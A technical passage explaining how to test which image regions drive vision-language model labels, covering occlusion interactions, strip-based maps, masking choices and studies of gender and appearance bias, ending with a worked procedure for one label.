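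Suppose a VLM labels a person "woman" if either her face or her long hair is visible. Hiding one region at a time leaves the label unchanged, so both regions look unused.

Testing all four combinations reveals the problem. This table gives invented log-odds of "woman" against "man" (the "woman" logit minus the "man" logit) for four possible models. A positive number means the label is "woman".

| How the model works | Face and hair visible | Face only | Hair only | Neither |
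|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either region is enough | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −1 |
| The regions add up | 5 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Only the face counts | 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| The model needs both | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first two models produce the same four labels, but hiding the hair lowers the log-odds by 0.5 in the first model and by 3 in the second. An analyst who counted only changed labels would miss this difference.

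Let $y_{FH}$ be the log-odds with both regions visible, $y_F$ with only the face, $y_H$ with only the hair and $y_0$ with neither. The average effect of the face is

$$\phi_F = \tfrac12\big[(y_{FH} - y_H) + (y_F - y_0)\big]$$

which is the average that Yuan and colleagues use to divide credit between image and text. It is 3 for the first model and 3 for the second, so it shows that the face matters but not whether the hair could replace it. The interaction does show that:

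$$I = y_{FH} - y_F - y_H + y_0$$

The value is −5 for the first model, 0 for the second and third, and 6 for the fourth. A negative value means the regions can substitute for each other, and a positive value means they work only together.

Four regions have 16 combinations, and testing them all still takes little compute when the label is one word. But the analyst needs to include every region that might matter. If a dress is also enough for "woman", hiding the face and the hair changes nothing, and all three look unused.

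*AIM-CoT* (2025) reports that masking the 50 regions with the most attention reduced performance, averaged over four VLMs, by 0.73 percent on one benchmark and 0.55 percent on another. Redundancy may explain these small drops. But the attention could also have been on patches that the answers didn't need, such as attention sinks, or the questions could have been answerable from their text. Removing regions isn't enough to determine which of these explanations is right.

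### Showing the model one strip at a time

The method in *AnswerMap* tests sufficiency. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical strips, normally eight of each, and shows the model each strip with nothing around it. For every strip, the model has to say whether the thing named in a query is present. The method ignores the written answer and uses the logits of "yes" and "no". For horizontal strip $i$, the probability of "yes" is

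$$p_i^{\text{row}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

and the same formula gives $p_j^{\text{col}}$ for vertical strip $j$. The value of the map where the two strips cross is their product:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

If the row and column strips that cross at a truck have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, that cell gets their product, 0.72. Another cell in the same row gets only 0.09 if its column has a probability of 0.1. The map takes 16 runs of the model, whereas hiding each of the 64 cells in turn takes 65, including one for the intact image. The method needs only the probabilities of the first answer token, so it also works on closed models that provide them. The researchers show examples from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol.

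In the agreement test, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-4B to point at a described object. They scored each map by the probability that it ranks the cell the model pointed to above a random one, so chance is 0.5. The strip map scored 0.82. Multiplying a map made from three strips each way by one made from five raised the score to 0.85. A map made by hiding one cell at a time scored 0.65.

In the deletion test, the model answered the question again with grey covering the eight image cells, out of 64, that scored highest on the heatmap. The table shows how often a correct answer changed. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and how they relate.

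| How the region was chosen | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Strip map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Hiding one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| At random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The strip map clearly found regions that mattered more than those with the most attention. Its lead over hiding one cell at a time is less certain, because the two methods were within one percentage point of each other on TextVQA for three other models. For those models, the strip map's main advantage is that it needs a quarter of the runs. The lower figures for GQA are probably closer to what an analyst should expect for labels that describe people, since the text on a sign is in one place while evidence for "nurse" may be spread over a uniform, a badge and a ward.

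On a blank image, all strips look alike, so the map is flat and agreement is exactly at chance. When the researchers used the picture from another example but kept the original point, agreement was 0.475, or about chance. The location of the heat therefore comes from the image, but the answer may not. A model biased toward "yes" raises every strip's probability, and the map's highest value was no better than chance at predicting whether an answer needed the image.

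The researchers deleted the whole image to find out which answers depended on it. Deleting only the region marked by the map changed 57.4 percent of the answers that depended on the image, but also 22.0 percent of those that did not. In the latter cases, the model probably guessed correctly when it saw no image, but the parts left visible after the region was deleted led it to a different answer. A changed label is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model needed the region.

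Some labels also change more easily than others. When Qwen3-VL-4B labeled an object as present, deleting the map's region reversed 41.0 percent of the correct labels and 69.5 percent of the incorrect ones. Random deletions reversed 1.4 and 11.2 percent, respectively. A high reversal rate can therefore reflect low initial confidence, so comparisons between groups should use labels with similar original log-odds.

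Testing each strip separately can miss context that affects how a model labels a person. The model has to decide whether a strip contains a happy person, so a good model answers "no" for a strip of balloons, even if the balloons led it to label the whole photograph "happy". The map would then show where the model recognises a happy person, but not necessarily which parts of the photograph produced the label.

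The strips also fit people badly. A strip through the woman's eyes includes the hair on both sides of her face and the wall behind her, so the product can't separate hair from face. If two guests in different parts of the photograph are happy, the map also highlights the two empty cells where their rows and columns cross. Finer strips don't help, because agreement almost disappeared with 40 of them. A smile cut into slices is probably hard to recognise. For a person's category, it makes more sense to show the model the face alone, then the hair alone, and ask the original question each time.

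### What to put in place of a region

Hiding a region means putting something else there, and the replacement can affect the label too. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed image classifiers towards unrelated categories and made them worse at using the rest of the picture. If a grey box over the woman's face changes "happy" to "unsure", the cause may be the missing smile or the box itself.

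They dropped the patches before the encoder processed them, which greatly reduced the problem in vision transformers. This also avoids the mixing between patches that limits tests on later visual tokens. But it requires access to the model's code, and a VLM trained on complete grids may not handle missing patches well.

The outline of a mask can also reveal what it covers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a model can get information from the pattern of removed pixels. A black shape cut exactly along a woman's hair still shows that her hair is long, just as the silhouettes in Lan and colleagues' experiment still showed the missing objects. A rectangle hides the outline but also removes part of the shoulders and the wall. One compromise is to use the same large mask shape for everyone, scaled to the size of the head.

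Blur looks less artificial than a grey box, but Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, warn that it can leave a region's meaning intact and that a solid colour can add a new meaning. Long dark hair, for example, is still long and dark after blurring. Blur works better for expressions, because a strong enough blur removes the shape of the mouth. The choice doesn't always matter, since replacing grey with blur in *AnswerMap* hardly changed the deletion result (54.0 percent with blur, 53.4 percent with grey).

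*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) automates the blurring. A parser finds the main noun in the question, one model draws a box around that object, and another turns the box into a pixel mask. When the first model finds nothing, the program blurs the whole image. This happened for fewer than 3 percent of the questions in two benchmarks but about 19 percent in a third, which contains many charts. With this fallback, a study of hair would count the effect of blurring the whole photograph as an effect of hair, so it is safer to drop photographs in which the model finds no hair.

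**Inpainting** fills the region with new content from an image generator. Jojic and colleagues use it to search for the regions that matter to a VLM. They divide the image into objects, redraw each one with Stable Diffusion 2, and select the object whose replacement most lowers the model's support for the correct answer. They repeat this until replacing another object no longer lowers that support, then keep only the regions on which two models agree. They obtained regions for 2,019 of 5,000 questions.

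Redundancy could account for some of the failures, because the search can stop before it replaces two interchangeable objects together.

Their inpainting also adds evidence in place of what it removes. A VLM first lists what should appear in the gap to make the correct answer false, and the generator draws that. For hair, nearly any realistic filling has this effect. If a woman's long hair is replaced with short hair, the new hair is a cue for "man", so the label may change even if the original hair contributed little. The only neutral replacement would be hair that is equally common among men and women, and generators have their own biases in how they draw such hair.

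**Size-matched random regions** measure the general damage caused by hiding part of an image. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) describes a careful version that blocks attention instead of pixels. In images made of four equal cells, the researchers blocked a set of attention heads from one cell or another and compared the results. Because the blocks are the same size, their general effects should cancel. The researchers also applied the same block to a picture that didn't contain the object in question.

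Analysts can hide a piece of wall as large as the face, then subtract the resulting drop in the log-odds of "happy" from the drop caused by hiding the face. The subtraction doesn't correct for the fact that a grey box is less disruptive on a plain wall than in the middle of a person. It therefore helps to ask the model a second question about the photograph with the face hidden, such as whether the scene is indoors. If hiding the face lowers the log-odds of "indoors" as much as those of "happy", the box itself is probably the cause.

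An object can be tested on many backgrounds instead of a blank one. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto random backgrounds and compared each combined picture's vector with the sum of the object's and background's separate vectors. Over 300,000 pictures, the average cosine similarity was 0.82 for a CLIP model and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a related model. Some of that similarity would arise anyway, because the image vectors of such models all point in roughly the same direction. Still, the result suggests that object and background contribute almost separately to the combined vector.

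If so, averaging the vectors of one object on $K$ backgrounds leaves the object plus an average background, and a random remainder whose variance is proportional to $1/K$. An analyst could paste the woman onto 100 backgrounds and average the label's score. The spread of the 100 scores would also show how much the background affects the score. But cutting her out can leave visible edges, and a background can look absurd behind her, so every score includes the effect of an unnatural picture.

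### Objects, backgrounds and measured gender bias

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* altered images from four collections, including PHASE and FACET, while leaving the person unchanged. It blacked out 10, 20 or 30 percent of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the hues, or changed the brightness.

They first checked which of these features correlate with gender. In PHASE, a classifier correctly guessed a person's gender 81 percent of the time from a list of detected objects and 66 percent of the time from a photograph with the person's bounding box blacked out, compared with 50 percent by chance. The first figure is hard to interpret because the detected objects can include clothes, such as a skirt. The second may partly reflect the shape of the blacked-out box, since a tall, narrow box suggests a different posture from a wide one.

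They then asked VLMs questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. The gap between men and women is

$$\text{YGap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{woman})$$

and the effect of a change to the images is the difference it makes to the gap, as a percentage of the original gap. With the strongest changes in PHASE, the average effect over the four generative models was 24 percent for objects, 21 percent for backgrounds, 7 percent for hues and 4 percent for brightness.

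This is good evidence that surroundings affect how VLMs judge people. The percentages are less useful for comparing models, because a small original gap inflates them. If the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.02, the effect is 100 percent, although only one answer in a hundred has changed. The researchers excluded gaps below 0.005, but many small ones remain. For Qwen2-VL on FACET, hiding 10, 20 and 30 percent of the objects changed the gap by 41, 2 and 69 percent, which looks more like noise than a steady influence.

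The study also doesn't report how many individual labels changed. Opposite changes can cancel, so the gap could stay stable even if many labels changed. Without random masks of the same size for comparison, some of the effect of hiding objects could come from the black shapes themselves. The researchers avoided generated replacements because the generator could add its own biases.

### Changing one thing about a person

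Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, accepted that risk in return for finer control. They generated 500 faces, then used an image editor to make about 50 versions of each, with a different hairstyle, glasses, a tattoo or other clothes. Six VLMs chose one description from each of 25 pairs, such as "wealthy" or "poor" and "honest" or "fraudulent". For every face and pair, they compared how often a model chose the more favourable word before and after the edit. They used twelve prompts with different orderings and random seeds to keep a word's position from deciding the result.

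Clothing had the largest average effect, at 4 to 5 percentage points. Changes to hair length and colour had an average effect of about half a point, but this average combines opposite effects. Long hair made the favourable answer 2.1 points less common for men and 0.6 points more common for women.

These results come from changing the hair itself, so they are relevant to Dogan and colleagues' concern about hair. But the questions were mostly about character and status, and every original face had a neutral expression, so hair could still affect a label like "happy" even if it has little effect on "honest".

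The clothing edits also changed the framing. The original pictures show only the head and shoulders, while the edited ones show the whole body, so Kolli and colleagues warn that the two also differ in posture, body shape and the size of the face. Comparing two outfits avoids most of this problem, because both pictures show the whole body. For young people, business clothes raised favourable answers by 8.5 points and streetwear lowered them by 6.7, a difference of about 15 points that the framing can't easily explain.

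The researchers reviewed 90 percent of the images by eye, and 98 percent of those passed. A reviewer can catch a changed nose but might miss a slightly warmer skin tone that a model might detect. Asking the editor to redraw a face without changing anything would show how much the editing alone affects the answers.

### Tight and loose crops of faces

Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, compared two crops of the same 2,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection with labels for perceived gender and race. The tight crop shows little beyond the face, and the loose one adds the surroundings. They tested ordinary VLMs and diffusion VLMs, which begin with a blank answer and fill in its words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. This table shows how often five of the models gave the expected gender:

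| Model | Women, tight | Women, loose | Men, tight | Men, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 94.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 93.1% | 95.9% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| LLaDA-V (diffusion) | 73.1% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| LaViDa-Dream (diffusion) | 96.7% | 98.0% | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| MMaDA (diffusion) | 68.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.9% |

For LLaVA-1.5, the tight crop was nearly always enough, and the surroundings made no difference. LLaDA-V and MMaDA needed more than the face to recognise many of the women. Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that these models do not have enough information about female faces without context.

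The loose crop adds hair, neck, clothing and background, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helps. Hair seems the most likely, given how much people rely on it. The loose crop also makes the face smaller in the picture. If the margin on each side is a multiple of the face's width, the face fills two thirds of the picture's width in the tight crop and less than a third in the loose one. The improvement came despite this loss of detail, so the benefit of context may be larger than the measured improvement.

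With the loose crop, LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy on race labels rose by only 3 percentage points, but the results differed widely by group. The share of faces given the expected label rose by 27 points for Latino faces and fell by 18 points for White faces.

Of the four combinations, this experiment tests the face alone and the face with its context. It does not test the loose crop with the face hidden, which would show whether the context is sufficient by itself.

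### A figure added to an empty scene

Adding a person avoids the problem of filling a hole. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, researchers made versions of the same kitchen with nobody in it, with a man, with a woman and with both. They measured the gender association of each visual token by converting it into the format of the model's text vectors, then finding the 20 closest words in a balanced list of male and female terms. The score is

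$$\text{LALS} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is 1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. For a whole image, they average the 5 percent of tokens with the strongest scores.

Ten scenes without people had an average score of 0.001. Adding a man or a woman moved the score in the expected direction, mostly at the tokens where the person stood. The same happened at a construction site. A previously neutral kitchen stayed mostly neutral around the added figure, so the test is also a useful check on how far information spreads between patches.

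The main experiment used faceless or hidden figures in 15 occupations, and the models' internal associations often differed from their answers. When forced to guess gender, four VLMs called the hairdressers male in 88 to 97 percent of images, although 92 percent of hairdressers in the United States are women. In the middle layers, the visual tokens for hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers were more strongly associated with "female", but this association faded in the later layers. A heat map made from the middle layers could therefore highlight evidence for "female" that does not determine the label.

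To test whether the association has any effect, the researchers removed a female-minus-male direction from the visual tokens in one middle layer of Qwen2-VL. "Female" answers for nurses fell from 65 to 30 percent. In a second experiment, adding a female direction raised "female" answers across three occupations from about 22 to 100 percent, while adding a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. The samples were small (20 to 30 images per occupation), but the changes were large.

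Changing the colour of one garment also shifted the gender association. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female association for nurses compared with blue ones, and a pink hat roughly halved the male association for construction workers. This edit is narrower than most because pose and setting stay the same. The published results cover only the internal score, so it isn't clear whether the colour changed any labels.

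The researchers don't report what the models answered without an image, and those answers would help explain the male default. If the models answered "male" 90 percent of the time without an image, the hairdresser result would mostly reflect the wording of the question.

### Running the model without the image

How much this control matters depends on the task. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions without the images, and at least one model answered correctly in 46.1 percent of cases. That criterion is generous, since five independent guesses among four options would include a correct one 76 percent of the time. The benefit of having the image is a more informative measure, and it ranged from 1.2 percentage points on a set of medical questions to 77.3 on a set about documents.

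In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79 percent of the questions asked without images. When a model declines to answer, the analyst can read the label logits, if they are available, or send a plain grey picture.

The prompt is the same for every photograph of a person, so one run without an image gives baseline log-odds for the whole collection. If the log-odds of "happy" over "neutral" are 1.5 without an image and 2 with the party photograph, the photograph has added only 0.5. The baseline can also come from a grey image or from the average log-odds over photographs of other people. The average has the advantage of using only ordinary pictures as inputs, and it shows how much this photograph's log-odds differ from those of a typical one.

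### A procedure for one label

These steps combine a heat map with changes to the image, using "happy" against "neutral" as the example:

1. Choose the expected region, here the face, before looking at any results. Fix the beginning of the answer and record the log-odds of the two labels.
2. Run the prompt without an image and with a grey one. Report separately the photographs whose log-odds barely differ from these baselines.
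3. Make a heat map for the difference between the two logits and score the regions. Use the scores to choose a competitor to the face, such as the balloons.
4. Run all four combinations of face and competitor, visible or hidden. Repeat them with a second way of hiding, and use masks that don't follow the outline.
5. Hide an area of the same size elsewhere, and ask an unrelated question about each altered photograph.
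6. Replace the evidence instead of hiding it. Give the woman a neutral expression and leave the balloons, then keep her smile and replace the party with an office. Paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region, and include an edit that redraws the region without changing its meaning.

Suppose a label's log-odds are 4 for the original photograph and −0.5 without an image. They are 3 with the face hidden, 3.8 with the balloons hidden, −0.4 with both hidden, and 3.9 with a piece of wall hidden. The label changes only when both the face and the balloons are hidden, so neither is necessary and the model can use either. The interaction between them is −3.2, and the average effect is 2.6 for the face and 1.8 for the balloons.

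Step 6 shows whether the label follows the woman's expression or the balloons when the two conflict. If the log-odds fall to −2 when she has a neutral expression among the balloons, her expression determines the label whenever it is visible, and the balloons matter mainly when it is hidden. If the log-odds stay at 3, the model labels her happy regardless of her expression, so the label is not grounded in it, even if most of the heat was on her smile.
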